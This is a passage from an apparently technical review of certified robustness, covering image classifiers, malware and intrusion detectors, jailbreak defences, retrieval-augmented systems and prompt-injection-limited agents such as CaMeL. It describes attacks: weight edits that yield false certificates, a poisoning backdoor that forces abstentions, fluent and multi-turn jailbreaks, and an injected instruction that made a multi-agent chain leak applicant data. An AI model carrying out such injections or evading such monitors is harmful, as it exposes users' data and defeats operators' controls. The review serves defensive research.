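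Most of these errors are tiny, and one is in the thirteenth decimal place. An attacker gains almost nothing from an adversarial example just inside the radius instead of just outside it. But the errors grow with the number of inputs and calculations, and they reached about 1,000 on an artificial linear model with extreme values. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is therefore unreliable. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein note that one can easily construct a linear classifier for which even a margin of 0.1 fails.

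They propose rounded interval arithmetic instead. The certifier replaces each number with a range that is sure to contain the true value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up at every step. It then reports the lower end of the final range as the radius. This reduced the attack's success to zero on the random linear classifiers.

### Certifiers with verified code

Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) identifies three exploitable flaws in the certifier that Leino and colleagues released for Lipschitz-limited networks.

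The most serious flaw affects networks with very small weights. Halving every weight in one layer and doubling every weight in the next leaves the network's answers unchanged, but after enough repetitions the certifier computed a Lipschitz constant L that was far too small, and so gave enormous radii. Tobler and colleagues did this to a digit classifier with no special robustness. The certifier reported 98.42 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

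Another mistake made the certifier approve any input whose labels all had equal scores. An attacker who knew the weights could search for such an input and get a certificate at any radius. The third flaw came from rounding, which turned the Lipschitz constants of networks with tiny weights into zero.

In response, they wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier uses exact fractions and approaches each layer's constant from above, so it cannot understate L. The method Leino and colleagues used does not guarantee this. The proof covers the program as well as the theory, but only for simple fully connected networks, and it assumes that the network calculates without rounding.

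Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested that last assumption. He found false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He also searched for ordinary image files that would contradict a certificate at the radii people use, between 0.14 and 0.3, and found none.

The result changed when the attacker could edit the weights. Murray added a million to every output of the last hidden layer and set the next layer to subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers around a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.03 gives a million, and subtracting a million then gives 0 instead of 0.03. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33 per cent accurate, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images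 at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false, because Murray found another image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Similar edits produced at least 204 false certificates on a clothing dataset and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 per cent of the images certified there.

Murray's remedy requires the top score to lead by the usual margin plus an allowance for the most that rounding could shift the scores anywhere within the radius. The new certifier rejected every certificate he had shown to be false and takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. On the digit classifier, the allowance reduced certified accuracy only from 95.4 to 95.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 36.0 to 17.0 per cent, or to 27.5 per cent when he first measured the model's rounding errors with more precise arithmetic. The certifier could not approve any input in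 the 16-bit format, which operators use to save memory. A computer has checked the method's proofs, but the program that runs the method is ordinary Python that has not been proved correct.

Other leading tools have the same gap. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which won this year's verification competition, among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

Rounding is a minor concern next to spoofed certificates and ordinary mistakes when an organisation trains its own model, but a serious one when a supplier provides it, because the supplier controls the weights. The buyer should use a certifier that allows for rounding in the deployed model's exact number format, and should also attack the model inside the certified radii on a sample of inputs. A single successful attack proves that a deterministic certificate is false, and such a test would have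 exposed the 98.42 per cent score at once. Cullen and colleagues also want the field to build shared, open code that outsiders can audit, and cite OpenDP, which does this for privacy software.

### Availability: making the system abstain

A system that abstains passes work to a fallback, so an attacker can do harm by forcing abstentions, without getting a wrong answer accepted. Lorenz and colleagues demonstrated this with a backdoor that makes certification fail. Their trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of an image. The model handled other images normally but lost most of its certificates on images with the square.

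An attacker who supplies the finished model can train it to behave this way. One who can only add examples to someone else's training data can put the trigger on a few images and give them random labels. The model can't learn a consistent label for the trigger, so its scores for different labels stay close together, but a certifier needs a clear gap between them. The table shows the results when such images made up 1 per cent of the training data. Radii are l-infinity distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

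| Task and training method | Radius | Certified, normal images | Certified, trigger images, no poisoning | Certified, trigger images, after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.02 | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.02 | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Digits, certified | 0.02 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Digits, certified | 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, certified | 0.01 | 73.5% | 73.4% | 32.2% |

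On normal images, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean models (third column), so a release test would not reveal the attack. The certificates in the fourth row survived, but most were for wrong labels, because the digit models with certified training labelled only 9 per cent of trigger images correctly on average.

The paper's abstract reports a fall in certification of up to 95 percentage points with 1 per cent poisoned data, but that figure comes from the version in which the attacker controls training. In that test, certification at a radius of 0.05 fell from 95 per cent to zero on trigger images, although the model still labelled 98.6 per cent of them correctly. The largest fall from poisoning alone was about 85 points, in a separate test on digits.

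If an attacker sent 5,000 trigger images to the poisoned digit classifier in the third row, about 3,300 would go to the fallback, compared with 140 if nobody had poisoned the model. Reviewing those 3,300 at the security analysts' pace of 20 to 30 items an hour would take 110 to 165 hours. Lorenz and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker hides the trigger in a popular software library. An app store that checks for malware would then have to review updates from honest developers by hand.

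They tried three existing defences against backdoors:

- Fine-pruning removes the units that are least active on clean data. Removing three-quarters of the units in one layer raised certification on trigger images from 16 to 38 per cent, compared with 91 per cent on normal images.
- Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that sends every image to one particular label. It found nothing, because this backdoor has no target label.
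- Trojan network detection looks for an unusually strong response in some of the model's scores. It also failed, because the trigger affected all the scores about equally.

Attackers can sometimes make a smoothed model abstain without a backdoor, as GhostCert's failed attempts often did. Changing an input by d lowers its smoothed radius by at most d. An attacker therefore needs a change larger than R − T to push an input with radius R below the threshold T, and a change of at least R + T to get a wrong answer accepted. If R is 0.4 and T is 0.25, these minimum distances are 0.15 and 0.65. Raising T to 0.35 changes them to 0.05 and 0.75, so a stricter threshold makes it harder to get a wrong answer accepted but easier to get an input rejected.

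Lorenz and colleagues say that a worst-case limit on how often attackers can force a system to abstain would help a great deal. For smoothing, the same argument gives such a limit, apart from sampling error. If attackers can change inputs by up to B, the system will still accept every input whose original radius is at least T + B. With T at 0.25 and 10,000 images a day, the smoothed ResNet-50 normally sends about 3,500 to the fallback. Attackers could raise that to at most about 4,500 with a budget of 0.25, or about 5,450 with a budget of 0.5. The limit doesn't cover attackers who submit random noise, or the white square, which is an l2 change of 4 on a black background.

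Lorenz and colleagues advise designing the fallback to handle the system's full load. That is feasible when the fallback is another model, but expensive when it is a team of reviewers. Limiting how many abstentions each sender can add to the queue costs less and prevents one attacker from filling it. This wouldn't stop the software library attack, in which honest senders submit the triggers, so the operator should also track the abstention rate and check what the rejected inputs have in common when the rate jumps. A team that trains on outside data should record each example's source so that it can remove a poisoned source and retrain.

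## What have certificates achieved in malware and intrusion detection?

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs and hypothetical attackers. Malware and intrusion detection are a harder test. Malware writers already alter their files to evade detectors, and they gain money or access when they succeed. Attackers also don't change programs or network traffic by adding faint noise. The detector is one control among several, as in the earlier email example.

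*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) explains why lp norms suit files badly. A file is a sequence of bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so adding 0.07 to a byte makes no sense. The norms also can't compare files of different lengths. Even when the length stays the same, an attacker who inserts one byte at the front and drops one at the end changes almost every position with only two edits. *RS-Del* instead uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into the other.

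### Certifying a file against edits

Randomized deletion smoothing (RS-Del) deletes bytes at random instead of adding noise as ordinary smoothing does. The certifier makes thousands of copies of a file and deletes each byte in each copy with a fixed probability, such as 99.5 per cent. It then runs the detector on what is left of each copy and takes a majority vote. Developers train the detector on files with bytes deleted in the same way, so that it learns to recognise malware from the few bytes that remain.

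Deletion protects the vote because it often removes the attacker's edits. Suppose the attacker overwrites r bytes, and the deletion probability is p. In a share pʳ of the copies, every overwritten byte disappears, and what remains is exactly what the original file would have left. At worst, the attacker wins all the other copies. If a share μ of copies voted "malicious" before the attack, at least μ − (1 − pʳ) still do afterwards. Huang and colleagues prove the same limit for any mix of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. The verdict holds while that share stays above one half, so the certified radius is

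r = ln(1.5 − μ) / ln(p), rounded down.

With p at 0.995, a unanimous vote gives 138 bytes, and a radius of 128 bytes requires about 97.4 per cent of the votes.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. On one set of Windows programs, accuracy was 98.9 per cent without smoothing and 96.5 per cent at a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent. Certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91 per cent. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, one short of the maximum for that deletion rate, so the rate limited the certificates more than the detector did. Raising the rate to 99.9 per cent increased the median to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7 per cent. The trade-off was worse on a second dataset, from the scanning service VirusTotal, where accuracy fell from 98.9 to 86.9 per cent for a median radius of only 68 bytes.

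Whether 128 bytes is a lot depends on the attack. Huang and colleagues ran a set of YARA rules, which are hand-written patterns for spotting malware, and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83 per cent of the matches. Editing that many bytes could therefore defeat most such rules. But four of the six published attacks they tried on learned detectors changed files by far more than the certified radius, which had a median of about 0.06 per cent of the file's size. The smoothed detector still resisted four of the six attacks better than the ordinary one, though no certificate guaranteed this.

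A fixed deletion rate also leaves far fewer bytes in short files than in long ones. At 99.5 per cent, a file of 10,000 bytes keeps about 50 and a file of 10 million keeps about 50,000. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) varies the rate with the input and was tested on language tasks. Neither fixed nor variable deletion can protect a detector that runs the file and watches what it does, because a program with most of its bytes missing won't run.

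### Voting over chunks

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) cut a file into chunks of equal size, classify each chunk separately and take a majority vote. There are few enough chunks to classify them all, so the method needs no random copies and the certificate holds with certainty.

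A file of 1,048,576 bytes splits into 32 chunks of 32,768 bytes. If 24 chunks vote "malicious" and 8 vote "harmless", an attacker who controls seven chunks can at most change the vote to 17 against 15, so the verdict stands. The attacker can therefore overwrite any unbroken stretch of up to 196,609 bytes without changing the verdict, because it touches at most seven chunks. Appended bytes add new chunks without changing the old ones. The verdict survives 15 added chunks, or about 490,000 bytes, even if they all vote "harmless".

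These figures look far better than 137 bytes, but they assume that the attacker keeps the changes together. Changing one byte in each of eight chunks is outside the guarantee, whereas RS-Del covers more than a hundred changed bytes anywhere in the file. Content inserted near the front shifts every later byte. Unless its length is a multiple of the chunk size, every later chunk changes and the count above guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues object that few papers on evading malware detectors assume a single altered stretch, and that many published attacks violate that assumption.

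### How certifiable detectors compare with ordinary ones

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors under the same conditions. Twenty-four were certifiable versions of four neural networks, each using random deletion, random masking or one of four ways of cutting up a file. The other six were the four original networks, a network that treats files as pictures, and EMBER GBDT, a set of decision trees that uses features chosen by experts, such as the functions a program imports.

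They trained every detector on programs from 2017 or earlier and gave it four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Accuracy** is the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on test files from the same period.
- **Ageing** is the F1 score on 125,921 files dated from January 2019 to April 2022.
- **Resistance** is the share of altered malware that the detector still catches, averaged over attacks of increasing size.
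- **Speed** falls as the time per file rises, measured on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

The overall score is the average of the four. The table shows some of the results. BBDnn is a network that reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file.

| Detector | Accuracy | Ageing | Resistance | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
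| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, chunks of fixed size | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, 12 chunks | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| MalConv, random deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The two best certifiable detectors ranked third and fourth, and both use chunks. Those that use random deletion or masking mostly ranked near the bottom, largely because they were slow. Ponte and colleagues ran them on 100 copies per file, which took about three seconds (a speed score of 0.05) and gave only a verdict, not a certificate. They estimate that certified accuracy for random deletion would need about 4,000 copies per file, which would take two minutes at the same pace. When they left speed out of the average, BBDnn with random deletion rose from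 22nd place to fourth.

The certifiable versions of BBDnn were also easier to fool than the original. One of the attacks, GAMMA, copies sections of harmless programs into the malware, sometimes megabytes of them. In the 32-chunk example, 17 added chunks that vote "harmless" would be enough to outvote the 24 that vote "malicious". The original BBDnn processes only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, so it ignores most of the added content. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this short window may make it look more robust than it is. Chunk voting did help two weaker networks, raising the resistance of one from 0.01 to 0.19.

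The benchmark gave certifiable detectors an advantage by testing them only on files that Ponte and colleagues had optimised against other detectors, because attacking them directly took too much computing power. Such files are usually easier to resist than direct attacks. The resistance score, however, covers attacks of up to several megabytes, so a perfect guarantee for the first 137 bytes would add almost nothing to it. Ponte and colleagues also lacked the computing power to measure certified accuracy. Their results therefore show how well these detectors work as ordinary defences, but provide little evidence about the value of the certificates.

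### The false alarm rate

Ponte and colleagues set each ordinary detector's decision threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless files. They kept the certifiable detectors on a simple majority vote, because changing a detector's output might invalidate its certificates.

This matters because nearly all the files a company scans are harmless. Suppose it scans 100,000 files a day, 100 of them malicious. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 1,000 false alarms, and a rate of 5 per cent about 5,000. At the pace of 20 to 30 alerts an hour used earlier, analysts would spend 130 to 200 more hours a day on false alarms at the higher rate. The F1 score does not reflect this because about half the test files were malware. On an even mix, a detector that catches 95 per cent of malware and flags 5 per cent of harmless files scores 0.95, much like the certifiable detectors. On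 the company's files, only about one in fifty of its alarms would be real.

The obstacle is smaller than Ponte and colleagues suggest, because RS-Del's certificates remain valid at any voting threshold. Suppose a detector flags a file as soon as 5 per cent of the copies vote "malicious". An attacker must then push that share below 5 per cent instead of 50, which takes many more edits. By adjusting the threshold, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. Their formula implies that this took a threshold of roughly 5 per cent. A "harmless" verdict then needs about 95 per cent of the votes, and its radius cannot exceed about 11 bytes. This trade-off should usually suit defenders, because malware authors want their files labelled "harmless".

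A similar adjustment works for chunks. If five malicious votes out of 32 are enough to flag a file, then 24 malicious votes certify it against changes to 19 chunks. But a file cut into 12 parts has only 13 possible vote counts, so there may be no threshold that gives a false alarm rate close to 1 per cent. For random deletion, a team could choose the threshold using its own harmless files and then compute certificates for that threshold. Until someone repeats the comparison that way, we won't know how certifiable detectors rank at a false alarm rate analysts could accept.

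### Certifying features instead of bytes

Many detectors use a list of measurements, or features, rather than the raw file, and a certificate can cover changes to those features. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) tried this with 2,381 features per program, in groups of about 50. They trained decision trees on altered copies of each malicious sample, setting a fifth of the groups to zero and adding Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features. To classify a file, the system takes a majority vote over 50 copies altered in the same way.

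They tested it on malware rewritten by PyMetaEngine, which changes a file's machine code without changing what the file does. The table gives the share of this malware that each detector caught, with and without synthetic damage to the features.

| Feature groups damaged | Ordinary detector | Smoothed detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| 10% | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| 20% | 91.92% | 99.78% |
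| 40% | 84.14% | 99.60% |

The rewriting alone barely affected the ordinary detector, so there was almost nothing to defend against. The gap between the detectors appeared only when Giri and colleagues damaged the features directly, much as they had damaged the smoothed detector's training data. An attacker has to change the program itself, which may not change the features as intended.

The certificates are also doubtful. Giri and colleagues calculate the radius with the formula for Gaussian noise, whose proof requires noise on every feature the attacker can change, but their design leaves any given feature unaltered in about 72 per cent of copies. If the decision trees split on one feature at a value just above the file's own, nearly all the copies may be classified as malicious, and the formula would give a large radius. Yet a tiny increase in that feature could change the classification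 of about 72 per cent of the copies, so the certificate would be false.

Even a valid radius would be hard to interpret. In the paper's worked example, 90 of 100 copies vote "malicious" and the radius is 0.23. If a feature is a count, such as the number of sections in the file, the smallest change is 1, which is outside the radius.

### Smoothing only what an attacker can alter

Intrusion detectors often classify a flow, which is a summary of one network connection by features such as the number of packets, the bytes sent in each direction and flags. An attacker at one end controls what it sends but not what comes back. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, sorts the features by how much control the sender has over them. The perturbation budget limits the change to each directly controllable feature to a fraction of its range,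 so a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 5 per cent of the range, or several thousand bytes for a typical byte count. Li considers budgets below 0.15 plausible and budgets of 0.30 or more unrealistic. Li did not check that the altered traffic would still work as an attack.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026), the companion defence, adds noise only to the controllable features, during both training and certification. This gives an l2 certificate for changes to those features. Because the budget is an l-infinity limit, the certified radius must be at least the budget times the square root of the number of controllable features, by the conversion between norms described earlier. The table shows how many flows each of two language models classified correctly and certified at the radius needed for a budget of 0.05, with σ at 0.25.

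| Traffic dataset | Controllable features | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| RT-IoT2022, with more noisy training copies | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

Li calls budgets up to 0.15 plausible, three times the budget of 0.05. A budget of 0.15 needs radii between 0.56 and 0.78, but with σ at 0.25 and 200 copies per flow, no radius can exceed about 0.46. More noise would help. With σ at 0.5, the median radius for LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.76, above the 0.56 needed for that dataset, though Li reports coverage only for a budget of 0.05.

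Some of the changes a sender can make are large. A flag is either 0 or 1, so flipping one is a change of 1.0, more than twice the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25. Switching between the three protocols in RT-IoT2022 moves that feature by at least 0.5. The certificates in the table therefore cover no attack that does either, although Li lists flags and protocol among the features a sender controls directly. The scale of the features is also uncertain. Li describes features that run from 0 to 1, but also mentions StandardScaler, which normally divides by the standard deviation. If the experiments used it that way, a budget of 0.05 does not mean 5 per cent of a feature's range.

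Much of the apparent gain from restricting noise to controllable features comes from training the model on the same kind of noise. At a radius of 0.05 on CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B had 76 per cent certified accuracy with restricted noise, compared with 4 per cent when Li added noise to every feature. That model had trained only on noise in the controllable features. When Li trained a second model with noise on all features, ordinary smoothing reached 57 per cent. On HIKARI-2021, ordinary smoothing reached 99 per cent, against 82 per cent for the restricted version, and its certificates covered changes to every feature. Li also took the models trained on noise in all features and certified them on randomly chosen sets of features of the same size as the controllable set. The random sets averaged 72 per cent, against 70 per cent for the controllable features. The choice of features therefore mostly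 determines which attacks the certificate covers.

The test sets had only 120 to 168 flows, so differences of a few points mean little. Moving a model between networks exposed a more serious problem. Li took a LLaMA3-8B model trained on one dataset and tested it on another, using the three classes they shared. It was right 33.3 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, but it never abstained, so the abstention rate would not have alerted an operator to the failure.

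### Use in security products

None of these studies reports a security product that computes certificates for the files or traffic it scans. Machine learning is common in such products, and Li notes that Microsoft Copilot for Security already passes network data to a language model. Smoothing a language model used this way would require more than 200 runs per flow, which Li says rules out real-time use. The chunk-voting malware detectors are the closest candidates for a product that computes certificates, because they take about a hundredth of a second per file on an ordinary processor and can calculate a certificate from votes they have already counted.

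## Do certificates carry over to language models and agents?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A guarantee that small changes to the input leave the output the same is a poor fit for text. Adding "not" to a request changes one token and reverses the meaning, so a model that answers both versions alike is wrong. Rewording a sentence can change every token without changing the meaning. A classifier also picks its label from a fixed list, while a language model can often answer correctly in several ways, such as "Mount Everest" or "Sagarmatha" when asked to name the highest mountain.

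The biggest difference is that attackers needn't keep their changes small. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt meant to make the model produce something it should refuse, and the prompt doesn't have to look natural to anyone else. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for someone else, and the outsider may have written the whole email or page.

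Certificates against small edits still make sense for some tasks. For example, *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models against word-level changes such as synonym swaps. For jailbreaks, researchers have had to find other ways to limit the attacker.

### Removing part of the prompt

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, the first certified defence against jailbreaks, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It targets attacks that append a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request.

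1. Choose the longest added string to defend against, such as 20 tokens.
2. Run a safety filter, which labels text harmful or safe, on the whole prompt.
3. Delete the last token and run the filter again, repeating until 20 tokens are gone.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of the versions is the original request. The defence therefore catches every request that the filter would have caught without the added string. Its certified accuracy equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. That accuracy was 92 per cent with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100 per cent with a small classifier trained for the job.

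A filter that flagged every prompt would also score 100 per cent, so false refusals matter as much. With strings of up to 20 tokens, the defence wrongly rejected 3 per cent of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2 per cent with the small classifier.

The number of filter runs needed depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. Covering up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt takes 21 runs. Covering a single block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes about 2,000. If the attacker can scatter tokens, covering three in a 100-token prompt takes about 167,000. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the deletions, but these have no guarantee.

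### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM, also from 2023, adapts the voting idea behind randomized smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, runs the model on every copy, and follows the majority on whether to refuse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the certificate. If α is the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the defence succeeds when at least half of the N copies fail, which happens with probability

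Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N.

With ten copies, the defence works 99.4 per cent of the time when α is 0.8 but 15 per cent when α is 0.3, so voting helps only if most altered copies already defeat the attack.

To calculate α, the defender must assume that the attack stops working once at least k characters of the added string change. Smoothing for images needs no such assumption. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing a small probability ε that the attack still works. This version is more believable, but the defender must still estimate k and ε from known attacks.

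Another kind of certificate covers attackers who can change only a limited number of tokens. As with random deletion for malware, each copy keeps only a random subset of the tokens, so some copies leave out the attacker's changes. The method is sound in principle, but it certifies little when each copy keeps most of the tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) claims an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for a model that sees 70 per cent of each prompt. That can't be right, because a single changed token would appear in 70 per cent of the copies, enough for the attacker to win the vote.

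The paper's theorem misstates the condition that its proof requires. If a share ρ of the copies contains none of the changes, the leading answer must be ahead by 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem states only 1 − 2ρ. With ρ at 0.3, the required lead is 140 percentage points, which is impossible. Under the correct condition, even a model that saw only 10 tokens of a 100-token prompt could be certified against at most six changes.

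### Jailbreaks with nothing to remove

Many jailbreaks are ordinary, fluent writing, such as a role-play scenario, with no odd string to delete or disturb. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six downloadable models. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
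|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 |

Neither defence changed the average much, and some of the differences are probably noise. A filter in front of a model can only block prompts, so erase-and-check can't have caused the rise from 0 to 11 per cent on DeepSeek-R1. More importantly, the filter classified every shortened version of a prompt the same way in all 1,800 runs, so deleting the end of the prompt never uncovered a plainer request.

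These results don't contradict the certificates, because such prompts fall outside their assumptions. But an operator can't limit jailbreakers to the attacks a certificate covers. Spreading a harmful request over four turns of conversation worked better still, succeeding 42 per cent of the time on average, even with a monitor on the conversation.

### Isolating retrieved documents

Many systems answer questions using documents they retrieve, for instance from the web. An attacker who controls a page can write anything on it, so the useful limit is on the number of corrupted documents rather than the size of an edit. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced the basic method, in which the model answers separately from each small group of documents and the answers are then combined. A corrupted document can affect only its own group's answer.

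Combining free text is the hard part. The 2024 method used keywords or next-word probabilities. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) criticises this approach for losing information and giving weak results when there is no attack, and proposes an alternative with four steps.

1. Ask the model the question once for each document, showing it only that document.
2. Use a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions.
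3. Find the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie.
4. Ask the question again, showing the model only that set.

With 20 documents, this takes 21 runs of the language model and 190 comparisons. The guarantee covers attackers who corrupt up to a fifth of the documents, or four out of 20. If the checker makes few enough mistakes, the chance that a corrupted document gets into the final set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, but the theorem doesn't give that chance for any particular number of documents.

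The theorem's limits on the checker's errors are strict. With 20 documents, four of them corrupted, the theorem applies only if the checker reports false contradictions between honest answers less than about 3 per cent of the time and, at that rate, misses contradictions with corrupted answers less than about 16 per cent of the time. The chosen checker is 91 per cent accurate on a standard test and 70 per cent accurate on a deliberately hard one. Those tests also count mistakes that wouldn't matter here, so the checker may be good enough, but an operator would have to measure these two error rates to find out.

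The method also assumes that a corrupted answer contradicts the honest ones. Shen and colleagues argue that it must, because the attacker wants the system to say something it otherwise wouldn't. That argument fits an attacker who promotes a rival product, but it fits less well if the attacker only adds a harmful link to a correct answer.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or query a database. Prompt injection is more dangerous for an agent because the planted instructions can lead to actions. One response is to accept that the model may be fooled and design the rest of the system to limit the harm.

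Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is a prominent example. Suppose a user asks an agent to find meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program that carries it out.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. The interpreter stores the result without showing it to the privileged model.
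4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks the tags against policies written in code.

An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the program sends only one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program pays overdue invoices and files the rest, a forged invoice can trigger a payment unless a policy stops it.

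CaMeL can lower task success because the program must anticipate everything before the agent has seen any data. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of undefended agents on AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection benchmark, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the task.

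On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Two older models accounted for most of that drop. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. For the newest models, the reason to use CaMeL is its guarantee against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

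The guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. In one test with three agents, all running CaMeL, the first read a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent pasted the resulting summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing untrusted values through a separate channel stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points.

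Agents that store data between requests have a similar problem, since an instruction stored today can take effect next week. *SPA* (2026) attaches labels to stored data so that the restrictions still apply in later requests.

The guarantee depends on the interpreter and the policies. The current interpreter misses some indirect influences, so a value can keep its "trusted" tag even though untrusted data determined it. The policies also examine one tool call at a time, so they can't express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing", as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT*. Their system checks the whole program against such rules before any tool runs, but it may reject some safe programs.

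### A proof that covers any model

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs for agents that, like CaMeL, fix their plan before reading untrusted text. The proofs compare the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and controls but never obeys planted instructions. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one couldn't also leak. By this definition, a calendar assistant can be secure even if it tells anyone who asks when its user is free, but not if it can be tricked into adding a password reset code to its reply.

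The main theorem is that an agent is secure, whichever planted instructions its model obeys, if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the model's timing doesn't depend on secrets, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not when each step happens. If the monitor waits until the agent has also read a secret, the secret can leak before the tools are withdrawn.

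An agent that has to answer an email after reading it can't work this way. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every call would also pass the test, so operators must measure task completion separately. The theorem requires every tool call to go through the monitor, and displaying a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server. It doesn't cover injections that do damage without leaking anything, or agents whose model chooses each action as it goes.

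### Certifying one decision by an agent

An agent may act on a faulty record even without an attacker. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies individual decisions against such faults, and is the closest of these methods to an ordinary robustness certificate.

In one example, a tool returns a risk score of 0.46, labelled as coming from a credit check, and the agent proposes to approve a payment. The limit for credit checks is 0.60. But the label could be out of date, and the score could come from a sanctions check, whose limit is 0.52. The score may also have risen by up to 0.10 since the tool recorded it.

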